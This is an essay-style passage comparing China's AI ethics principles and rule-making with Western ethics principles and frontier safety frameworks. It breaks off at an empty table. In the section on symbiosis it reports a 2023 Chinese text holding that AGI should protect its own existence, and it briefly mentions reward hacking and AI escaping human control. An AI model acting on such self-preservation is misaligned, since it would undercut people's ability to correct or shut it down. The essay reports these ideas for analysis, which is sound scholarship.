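# Chinese AI Ethics Principles and Western AI Safety Frameworks

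## Who writes AI principles in China, and what they are compared with

Since 2019, Chinese ministries, standards bodies, research institutes and companies have published many documents on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some are AI ethics principles, which are short, usually non-binding statements of values such as fairness, privacy and human control. Others set out how an organisation should review its research, test a model, or respond when a system behaves dangerously. Western governments, companies and research groups published the same kinds of documents over the same period, and some closely resemble the Chinese ones.

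Chinese authors may have drawn on Western AI ethics principles, many of which were already in print by 2019. They may also have drawn on Western alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and on detecting when they do not. These are separate questions, because a text can borrow heavily from ethics principles without using any alignment research. A shared word such as "safety" or "controllable" is not enough to show that a text drew on either.

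### The layers of Chinese rule-making

China has no general AI law. Regulators rely on broad statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and add narrow rules for particular technologies as they appear. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes this as "small-incision" legislation. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. The main AI documents fall into six levels, and only some of them bind companies.

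| Level | Who issues it | Examples on AI | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Yes, but Article 20 puts its duties on the state |
| Plans and opinions | Communist Party Central Committee, State Council | AI development plan (2017); opinions on science and technology ethics (2022) | Not directly; ministries act on them |
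| Ministry rules and measures | Cyberspace Administration (CAC), industry ministry (MIIT), science ministry (MOST) and others, often jointly | Recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022), generative AI (2023) | Yes |
| Standards | Standardization Administration, with technical committees such as TC260 | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory ones do; recommended ones do not |
| Expert-committee principles | Committee under the science ministry | Governance principles (2019), ethical norms (2021) | No |
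| Institute principles and industry pledges | Research institutes, industry alliances, companies | Beijing AI Principles (2019), industry self-discipline pledge (2019) | No |

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, official English text published by China Daily) ranks national laws above the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and ranks both above the "rules" that ministries issue. A ministry may issue rules only to carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, it may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights. When a subject falls under several ministries, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. AI nearly always falls under several, so the important AI rules tend to have three or four signatories.

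A binding ministry rule can be identified by the order that the head of the department signs to issue it. The law firm Haldanes places regulatory documents, such as notices and announcements, in a tier below departmental rules. Both tiers contain texts titled "measures", so the title is a poor guide to a text's rank. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI came out under a numbered order, while the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content came out with a notice. The difference affects enforcement because, under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a document below the rank of a rule cannot create a new penalty.

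Party and State Council opinions do not legally bind companies, but ministries treat them as instructions. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, gives an example. In December 2020 the Central Committee published an outline on building a rule-of-law society, the first Party policy document to ask specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A year later the CAC, China's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms. Rules on synthetic media followed in November 2022. Not every opinion leads to regulation. The State Council's "AI plus" opinions, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated, also encourage scholars to develop a theory of "AI for good".

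The CAC, which has written most of the binding AI rules, is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission. Party and state overlap elsewhere too. A 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law confirmed that other bodies "prescribed by law" may issue rules, and NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) cites the State Cryptography Administration as an example, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity.

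Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (Lexis China, 2017), organisations must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also publishes guides and frameworks that rank below standards, including its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Legal 500, although recommended standards are voluntary, regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. Companies must also file a public chatbot with the CAC before launching it, which means passing the regulator's standards, according to the research group China Media Project. A recommended standard can therefore have more effect on a Chinese model than any set of principles.

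Nearly all the Chinese texts that scholars compare with Western ethics principles are non-binding. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, describes who wrote them. Two of the seven members of the science ministry's expert committee were executives, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from the facial-recognition company Megvii. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government, led the work on the Beijing AI Principles. The industry pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of universities and technology firms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, leads the alliance.

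The same people were involved in several of these organisations. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran BAAI's ethics centre and sat on the science ministry's committee. Sheehan found a similar overlap in the binding rules: the CAC drafts them, but it relies on scholars from think tanks under other ministries, and provisions often originate in their published work. Xi Jinping sets the general direction and does not seem to have intervened in the detail. So what "China" borrowed usually depended on what a fairly small group of scholars, engineers and officials had read.

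### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, in the sense of freedom from accidents, and security, in the sense of protection against attackers or threats to the state, so translators into English have to choose between them. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), commits the state to improving AI ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* supervision. The law firm Haynes Boone translates "*anquan* supervision" as "safety supervision", while a commentary on the website of the legal publisher Chambers has "security supervision". An English reader would picture a product-safety inspector in the first case and a cyber-defence agency in the second, although the Chinese sentence is the same. The translation newsletter ChinAI avoids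 the choice by writing "Safety/Security".

Whether a translator renders *anquan* as "safety" or "security" determines which Western document looks like the nearest counterpart. Readers who see "AI safety" in a title compare the text with company policies on bioweapons or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, while those who see "AI security" compare it with cybersecurity law and content regulation. Chinese standards cover both. According to China Media Project, a set of generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 main *anquan* risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed monthly. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Some of the other risks match international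 standards.

Alex Colville, who wrote that analysis, used it to dispute claims that Chinese and international thinking on AI safety are converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had seen strong similarities with international thinking on catastrophic risks in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US company Anthropic, had written that China cares about the same safety risks. Colville answered that ten of the 17 signatories had helped to draft the standards, so their idea of *anquan* probably put political security first. To check this, he asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Two named none and gave only assurances about government policy. The third named some but steered towards government-sponsored ones.

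That is good evidence of what companies must do to launch a product in China, but weaker evidence of what they meant by the pledge. A company can filter political content because the regulator requires it and also test for dangerous capabilities because its engineers worry about them. Later reports support the view that political requirements and safety concerns coexist. Human Rights in China (2026) cites a July 2026 study by two research groups, which found that political requirements are increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The only reliable way to compare such documents is risk by risk, because their titles are close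 to useless for this purpose.

### The 2017 development plan

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, before any of the Chinese principles existed. It is mainly an industrial plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the target for the core AI industry rises from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, by which time China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Each stage also has a target for governance:

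- by 2020, initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas;
- by 2025, an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies, together with the ability to assess and control AI security;
- by 2030, a more complete version of that system.

The expert committee therefore issued its 2019 principles and 2021 norms roughly on the schedule the cabinet had set. Their content may have drawn on foreign models, but the decision to have ethical norms was domestic and came nearly two years before the main European and intergovernmental texts.

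The plan calls for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing decisions and assigning responsibility, an ethical framework for collaboration between humans and machines, and a code of conduct for the people who design AI products. It also calls for supervision of algorithms from design to use. It commits China to taking part in global work on shared problems, including "robot alienation", and to keeping AI development within a "secure and controllable" range.

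"Controllable" (可控) became the standard Chinese policy word for AI that stays under human, and often state, control. China's National Security Law of 2015 had already set the goal of making core network technology and critical information systems "secure and controllable", which at the time mostly meant that foreign suppliers or hackers could not compromise them. The 2017 AI plan applied the phrase to control over AI, but it also described using AI for social control, through systems that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" to help maintain social stability. Nothing in the plan ties the phrase to alignment researchers' concern that a capable system might resist correction. This language was already in place when Xi said in 2018 that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", in Sheehan's translation.

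### Western ethics principles and Western safety frameworks

Western documents also fall into two families, and they differ in authorship, purpose and force.

The ethics principles came first. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers and others agreed on 23 principles. Many cover familiar values such as transparency, privacy and shared benefit. In April 2019 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. On 22 May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted five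 principles on values and five recommendations to governments, which are unenforceable, like the two earlier texts.

The Asilomar principles are unusual for an ethics document because they include ideas from the alignment community. One principle is about aligning the goals of highly autonomous systems with human values, and another is about strict controls on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The EU guidelines have little like this. A Chinese text that borrowed from Asilomar could therefore have picked up alignment ideas even if its writers had read no alignment research.

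Frontier safety frameworks are later and more technical documents. In each one, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The developer usually picks capabilities that could cause very large harm, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale hacking or the automation of AI research. It then sets a threshold for each, tests new models against the thresholds, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish such frameworks.

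Governments then wrote parts of this practice into law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires a framework that covers loss of control, among other things. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. President Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and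 hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

While the frameworks gained legal backing, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in any of them. It had undertaken to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did, but in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement criticising the company that November cited this decision as one reason to call it "not a safe AI company". The date of the Western text now matters as much in a comparison as the date of the Chinese one. A Chinese framework without a firm rule on stopping looked much weaker than Anthropic's policy in 2024, but the gap is smaller today.

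### Telling borrowing from resemblance

Citation is the most direct evidence of borrowing, which means taking an idea, a structure or wording from an identifiable earlier text or author. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, cite the EU guidelines and report that BAAI researchers had collected more than 20 sets of AI principles and analysed their common topics. They also refer to a survey of research on the safety of human-level AI and discuss reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure used to train it. Chinese scholars close to the subject thus knew Western work on both AI ethics and AI safety by 2020. However, a committee drafting norms may not draw on the sources that scholars cite, and official Chinese documents rarely carry footnotes. A 2019 report on ethical risks by the national group for AI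 standardisation is a partial exception. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, notes that the group reviewed the ethical standards of the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan before proposing two principles of its own.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the words are rare. In the best example on record, which is domestic, the technology company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the term ended up in the title of the 2022 rules. Sheehan could trace it because hardly anyone outside China used it. The term "people-centred" in Chinese documents is weaker evidence of EU influence, despite its resemblance to the EU's "human-centric", because the Chinese phrase (以人为本) had been a Party slogan since the early 2000s. Di Toro also finds that the meanings differ, since the EU guidelines give human beings a unique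 moral primacy, which China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics does not mention. A shared structure, such as the same risks in the same order, is stronger evidence than a shared adjective.

Dates are mostly useful for ruling out influence. Chinese regulators finalised the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so those rules cannot have been a reaction to it. The draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 plainly were a reaction to ChatGPT. An earlier date on a Western text is little proof by itself that it influenced a Chinese one, because drafts circulate before publication and many texts appeared within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2019.

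A report on AI safety from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, lists both Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as contributors. Ideas could have travelled through this contact, but the list does not show whether any did, or in which direction.

The drafters' own accounts are also evidence, and they can count against borrowing as well as for it. Chinese policy analysts told Sheehan that they had hoped to follow the European debate on the AI Act and learn from it, but the act moved too slowly and they had to go ahead without a foreign model. Such testimony deserves weight but also some caution, because people who write rules may want to look original at home and well read abroad.

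Two texts can also closely resemble each other because both drew on a third. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is an obvious candidate. A group of 24 experts, one of them from China, wrote it, and Di Toro notes that CAICT's 2022 white paper presented it as the broadest consensus that governments had reached. If a Chinese and a European text from 2023 both call for AI developers to protect the environment, one was not necessarily copied from the other.

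Authors may also be responding to the same technical facts. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act on a user's own computer, drew a surge of attention, and Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued a series of warnings. TC260 then published a report on AI agents that proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Engineers anywhere who watched such a program would have listed similar hazards. The trigger can also be local. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention and pushed regulators to look at deepfakes, and the concern then moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020.

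The idea of harmony in the Chinese principles may have older Chinese roots. The ethical norms of 2021 call for "human–computer harmony" and for self-reflection and self-discipline by those who work on AI. Di Toro connects this language to Confucian thought, where harmony means reconciling differences without erasing them. MERICS read the same idea in the 2019 principles alongside the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance", and suspected that it might mean preparing the public for more data-driven monitoring. The word can carry both meanings because Hu Jintao, then China's president, made the "harmonious society" a Party slogan in 2004.

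## The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD adopted its own AI principles. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the joint publishers as BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league involving Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Some press reports listed the three companies as individual endorsers, but the drafters' page names the league and not its members.

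### What the principles ask, and of whom

The English text of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 short principles in three groups. Its preamble calls for "a community of common destiny", one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans. The blogger greentfrapp (2019), in *Beijing's AI Principles*, informally compared the English text with the Chinese original and found no significant difference apart from some mistranslations.

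Seven principles cover research and development. Developers should build AI that benefits humanity and the environment, and respect people's privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. They should consider the legal and social risks of their products and take concrete steps to reduce them. Their systems should be robust, controllable, fair and open to audit, and should serve people whom AI applications tend to neglect. Open platforms should keep any one company from monopolising data. The principle on controlling risks shows why *anquan* is hard to translate. The English version uses "security" for data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for its surroundings.

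Three of the principles cover the use of AI. Users should know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it. The people it affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens. They should also have access to training that helps them adapt to AI, both psychologically and technically.

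The five governance principles concern society as a whole. They call for caution about applications that could eliminate many jobs, worldwide cooperation, rules that are revised as the technology develops, more detailed guidelines in each field, and long-term planning.

Only two of the 15 principles specify who has to act, one naming researchers and developers and the other naming users. Most of the rest use phrases such as "measures should be taken", and the principles on governance never mention a ministry or a regulator. For most of the principles, it would be hard to prove that a company had broken them.

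### Zeng Yi and the drafting

Zeng led the drafting and BAAI led the release. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that the science ministry backed the document and that BAAI consulted a range of stakeholders. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, inferred from the ministry's backing of BAAI that the ministry had "very likely" approved the text. The State Council did not write or endorse it.

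Zeng works on "brain-inspired" AI, which he hopes will have a sense of morality. In a profile for *Time*, Henshall (2023) traces this ambition to a university class in which the professor screened Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, a film about a robot that can love. Around 2016 Zeng became more worried about the risks of AI and began spending more time with policymakers. By the spring of 2019 he was working on two documents. The science ministry had set up its expert committee in March, according to New America's *Translation*, and the committee issued one of the documents, a set of principles, that June. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, lists him as a main drafter of those principles.

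### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The last principle, "Long-term Planning", interests AI safety researchers most. It encourages continued study of the "potential risks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence". In Zeng's later writing, AGI means AI that reaches the human level in every cognitive ability, superintelligence means AI that surpasses it, and augmented intelligence means technology that extends human minds, such as brain–computer interfaces. The principle also recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

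Its nearest Western counterparts are in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which have a whole section on longer-term issues.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | Research and development should conform to human values | Designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems' goals and behaviour align with human values (10) |
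| Competition | Global cooperation should prevent a "malicious AI race" | Developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (5); no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (18) |
| Very advanced AI | Encourage research on potential risks | Plan for and mitigate catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact (21) |
| Self-improving AI | No clause | Strict safety and control measures (22) |
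| Purpose | AI should always benefit society and nature | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity, not one state or organisation (23) |

The two texts address many of the same topics, but the Beijing clause is weaker. It does not mention catastrophe or extinction, and it encourages research, whereas the Asilomar Principles require mitigation and control.

The wording does not come from the Asilomar principles either, which never use the term AGI and do not cover augmented intelligence. The Beijing clause is much closer to *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu 2018), a paper Zeng had co-written five months earlier. The paper compared 27 sets of principles, nearly all from outside China, and found that most did not deal with AGI or superintelligence. It recommended "long-term strategic design" for both so that society could prepare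 for "potential risks" in advance. The Beijing clause repeats all these phrases with little change. Enmeng Lu, the paper's second author, also helped draft the Beijing principles.

The same paper lists the Asilomar principles first and discusses their calls to avoid a race between developers and to be very cautious about systems that improve themselves. Zeng therefore knew the clause on self-improvement when he led the drafting of a text without one. A research centre under the science ministry funded the paper, so the ministry was paying for a survey of foreign AI principles shortly before it set up a committee to write its own.

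Zeng also had personal contact with the people behind the Asilomar text. In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico. The programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists Zeng in a debate on possible paths to AGI with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Irina Higgins of DeepMind. A talk on research agendas for AGI safety and a panel of alignment researchers followed that morning. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who would soon join Zeng on the ministry's committee, sat on a panel about whether to build superintelligence at all.

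Brian Tse, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a talk on coordination with China at the conference. His slides, *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), end by calling for support for an "emerging 'Beijing Consensus in AI safety'" through local partnerships, work with researchers and technical workshops. This shows that at least one person in the Western safety community hoped to encourage something like the Beijing principles, but not that he or anyone else in that community helped write them.

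Tse's slides also contain the best evidence against a purely Western origin. They quote Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, saying that serious researchers should not touch "strong AI" because its arrival might be humanity's greatest survival crisis. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had warned of an irreversible end to humanity. Tencent's principles already included a precautionary principle that any future AGI or superintelligence should serve humanity's interests. Zeng had said that a course for students aimed partly to "prevent existential and potential risks". A Beijing drafter in 2019 could have taken the subject from Chinese sources, although some of these thinkers had certainly followed the Western debate.

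Another possible Western source was a set of guidelines from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which was second on Zeng's list of 27. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), the IEEE initiative that produced the guidelines had a committee on the safety of AGI and "artificial superintelligence". One of its chairs was Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the oldest alignment research groups. The committee's name is closer to the pairing of terms in the Beijing clause than anything in the Asilomar text.

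Zeng most likely took the idea that a list of ethics principles should cover AGI from several foreign texts, including the Asilomar principles, and then wrote the clause in his own terms. He would then have borrowed from Western AI ethics principles, including some that alignment researchers had helped to write. Borrowing from alignment research itself is much harder to find. The Beijing text includes none of that field's technical problems, such as how to specify a goal correctly or how to keep a system open to correction. "Conform to human values" is a moral standard for research and development, while Asilomar's tenth principle is about assuring what a system will do.

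### Optimizing symbiosis

Under the principle on "Harmony and Cooperation", people should face the effects of AI together, using "the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". The document does not explain the phrase. Gal, citing Zeng, relates it to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020, Zeng traced the idea to Confucian harmony around 500 BCE and listed it alongside the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of *ubuntu*.

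The phrase also implies a view of machines. The 2018 paper by Zeng and his colleagues had criticised existing principles for being centred on humans, and recommended treating both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng, Lu and Kang Sun developed this idea at length in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). The document treats AGI and superintelligence as forms of life and sets out duties for both AI and humans. It says AGI should respect human privacy and comply with the law. Humans, in turn, should respect AGI's privacy, not discriminate against it, and not threaten its survival for humanity's overall benefit unless it poses an extreme risk to human existence.

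The 2023 text says that AGI may not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, and that it should protect its own existence if this endangers no one. These rules are close to the first and third of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The list has no equivalent of Asimov's second law, that robots must obey human orders.

That omission puts symbiosis far from alignment research, where a system that protects its own existence is a standard example of what might go wrong. The 2023 text also supposes that a superintelligence would probably exceed humans in empathy and altruism, since it would exceed them in everything else. Bostrom, Zeng's opponent in the Puerto Rico debate, had argued years earlier that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Zeng had read the alignment researchers by at least 2020 and disagreed with them about the goal. His slides from that year place symbiosis on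 a map of visions for AI that includes MIRI's "friendly AI" and Berkeley's "human-compatible AI", and they quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later set of his slides, describes aligning AI with human values as very hard, but still easier than getting humans to adapt to the future.

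### The malicious race

The harmony principle also calls for global cooperation "to avoid malicious AI race". Two earlier Western texts, Asilomar's fifth principle and OpenAI's 2018 charter, raise a similar concern. The charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. Zeng's 2018 paper lists the charter, and Tse had written a Chinese version that year, so a drafter who wanted a clause on racing could have used the charter in either language as a model.

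The Beijing clause, however, does not define a malicious race or mention cutting corners on safety. A later essay by Zeng (2021) suggests that he had something broader in mind. He contrasts "vicious competition" with a "virtuous" kind, in which researchers share data, open-source code and common test problems. He mainly criticises countries that treat AI as a zero-sum game and try to isolate others. The United States had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist shortly before the principles came out, so Chinese readers had a recent example of such isolation. The clause probably combines a concern about safety, which has Western precedents, with an objection to American technology policy.

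In the same essay, Zeng makes one of his few direct statements about learning from abroad, crediting European countries with "a solid foundation of AI ethics and governance" and saying that the world's AI centres must learn from one another. He also told *Time* that he felt a duty to let the world know that Chinese scientists and policymakers had similar ideas. That aim gives him a reason to stress what the texts have in common, which makes his testimony about their similarity somewhat less reliable.

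### Early judgements

The document struck Western readers as familiar. *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that EISMD reposted, called it "remarkably similar" to the ethical frameworks of Western companies and governments. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) found a "remarkable similarity" to a framework of five themes they saw emerging in the West: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability.

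Morley and colleagues support this with a table that matches the Beijing principles to the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and two other lists. The match is good, but the table covers only the research and development group, so it omits the clauses on symbiosis, the AI race and AGI, which are all in the governance group. Morley and colleagues also call the consensus "fragile", because the lists use different terms and nothing stops a country from switching to another set when it suits. Gal, who looked at the whole document, agrees that it is closely aligned with international principles but considers its long-term outlook and its links to Chinese philosophy unique. "Unique" is too strong for the long-term outlook, given Asilomar.

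TechNode described the text as "bland and unsurprising" on the surface but argued that it had more substance than the OECD's, partly because it acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The site also pointed out that many Chinese researchers could read English and knew the Western statements, while few people outside China had heard of those from Tencent and Baidu. This difference matters for any question of borrowing. An English edition helped to correct the imbalance. Jack Clark, later of Anthropic, singled out the AGI clause and the emphasis on international cooperation. In *Import AI 149*, Clark (2019) expected the principles to be a "prism" through which the Chinese government would regulate AI.

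Others saw a conflict between the text and China's use of AI for surveillance. Packt Hub collected several reactions from social media. One person pointed to automated surveillance in Xinjiang, which showed none of the promised privacy, dignity or consent, and asked whether the principles were meant only for AGI. The security analyst Elsa Kania found some elements laudable and some "rather bizarre", and drew attention to the slogan about common destiny. TechNode made the surveillance argument at greater length, but said the drafters had probably written in good faith. Their good faith can be consistent with the state's surveillance, because they were scientists with no authority over the police.

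### What became of the document

The Beijing principles created no legal duties, so no authority has been able to enforce them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, a review from July 2019, made this point about all three Chinese documents of the time and added that guidelines elsewhere had the same weakness.

Within a month, the science ministry issued its own principles, which carried more official weight than BAAI's. MERICS calls the ministry's text the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics at that time. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports that a science vice-minister, speaking at BAAI's annual conference in October 2019, cited the national principles as the statement of China's basic attitude to responsible AI. Clark's prediction was therefore more accurate for the ministry's document than for BAAI's. The AGI clause survived in a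 milder form. In DigiChina's translation (2019), the last of the national principles calls for continued research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and Huang were both on the committee, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the stronger terms.

Zeng remained the document's most active user. His 2020 slides show the Beijing and national principles feeding into the ministry's AI projects, pilot zones and open platforms, but give little evidence that any project changed as a result. The closest example is his comment that end dates for some applications used against COVID-19 were announced in advance. His 2021 essay describes some Chinese schools that had installed systems to read pupils' facial expressions in class, which is hard to reconcile with the principle on informed consent. By his account, the schools suspended the systems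 after education departments and members of the public objected, which suggests that the real pressure came from those objections.

The call for more specific guidelines had some effect, mostly through Zeng's own group, which went on to write principles on biodiversity, climate and brain–computer interfaces. BAAI, universities and companies including Xiaomi and Megvii also endorsed a set of principles for children, *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. It requires a guardian's informed consent to collect a child's data and states that it is based partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

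Zeng later stated his views on advanced AI much more explicitly than the 2019 clause had. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. By April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), he was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and director of a city laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". "Superalignment" is a term from Western alignment research, which OpenAI had popularised in 2023 as a name for research on aligning superintelligent systems.

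## The science ministry's principles of 2019 and ethical norms of 2021

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles, an expert committee under the science ministry issued eight principles for "responsible" AI. The same committee published a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021, with separate instructions for officials, developers, suppliers and users. Neither text is binding, but they are the closest thing China has to an official statement of AI ethics.

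### Xue Lan's committee

The office that carries out the 2017 AI plan set up the committee in early 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates this to February, while New America gives March, citing the committee's chairman, Xue Lan. The committee was to research AI policy and look for areas of international cooperation. Its main task that year was drafting the principles, according to China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*.

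Xue is a public policy scholar and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. The World Economic Forum's profile *Xue Lan* lists a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 1991, a teaching post at George Washington University and a fellowship at the Brookings Institution. He also belonged to the advisory committee that the government formed in 2017 for the AI plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. He therefore knew both American policy research and the plan that the principles had to serve.

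The other academics were Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii came from companies. The eight principles do not mention any particular application of AI, including facial recognition, Megvii's main business.

A note published with the Chinese text, the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), describes an online call for suggestions, repeated discussions among experts and a wider round of comments, but names no contributors. New America reports that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, sent written recommendations for the committee's first meeting, but does not say what he recommended. Lee had become co-chair of the World Economic Forum's AI Council in January, according to his firm (Sinovation Ventures, 2019), so he could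 have passed on ideas from abroad.

Members talked about foreign guidelines when they launched the principles. Zeng said that some 40 countries and international organisations had already published theirs. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that he thought China should join the conversation and "provide its own knowledge and experience" so that everybody could learn from each other. He told Liu that many companies were developing "human-centric" approaches, but that China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. Zeng had compared 27 sets of principles in his 2018 paper. His remarks are good evidence that at least one drafter knew the foreign texts well, though they do not show that the committee worked from them.

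### The eight principles

The most useful text for comparison is an annex to a statement that G20 ministers issued on 9 June 2019, eight days before the Chinese principles. According to slides by the OECD, 42 countries had signed its AI recommendation in May, and the G20 principles were drawn from it. China was not one of the 42, but as a G20 member it had formally supported the OECD's principles on values by the time its own committee published. The right-hand column below uses the text of *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy (Annex "G20 AI Principles")* (2019) from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

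| Chinese principle | What it asks for | Nearest G20 wording |
|---|---|---|
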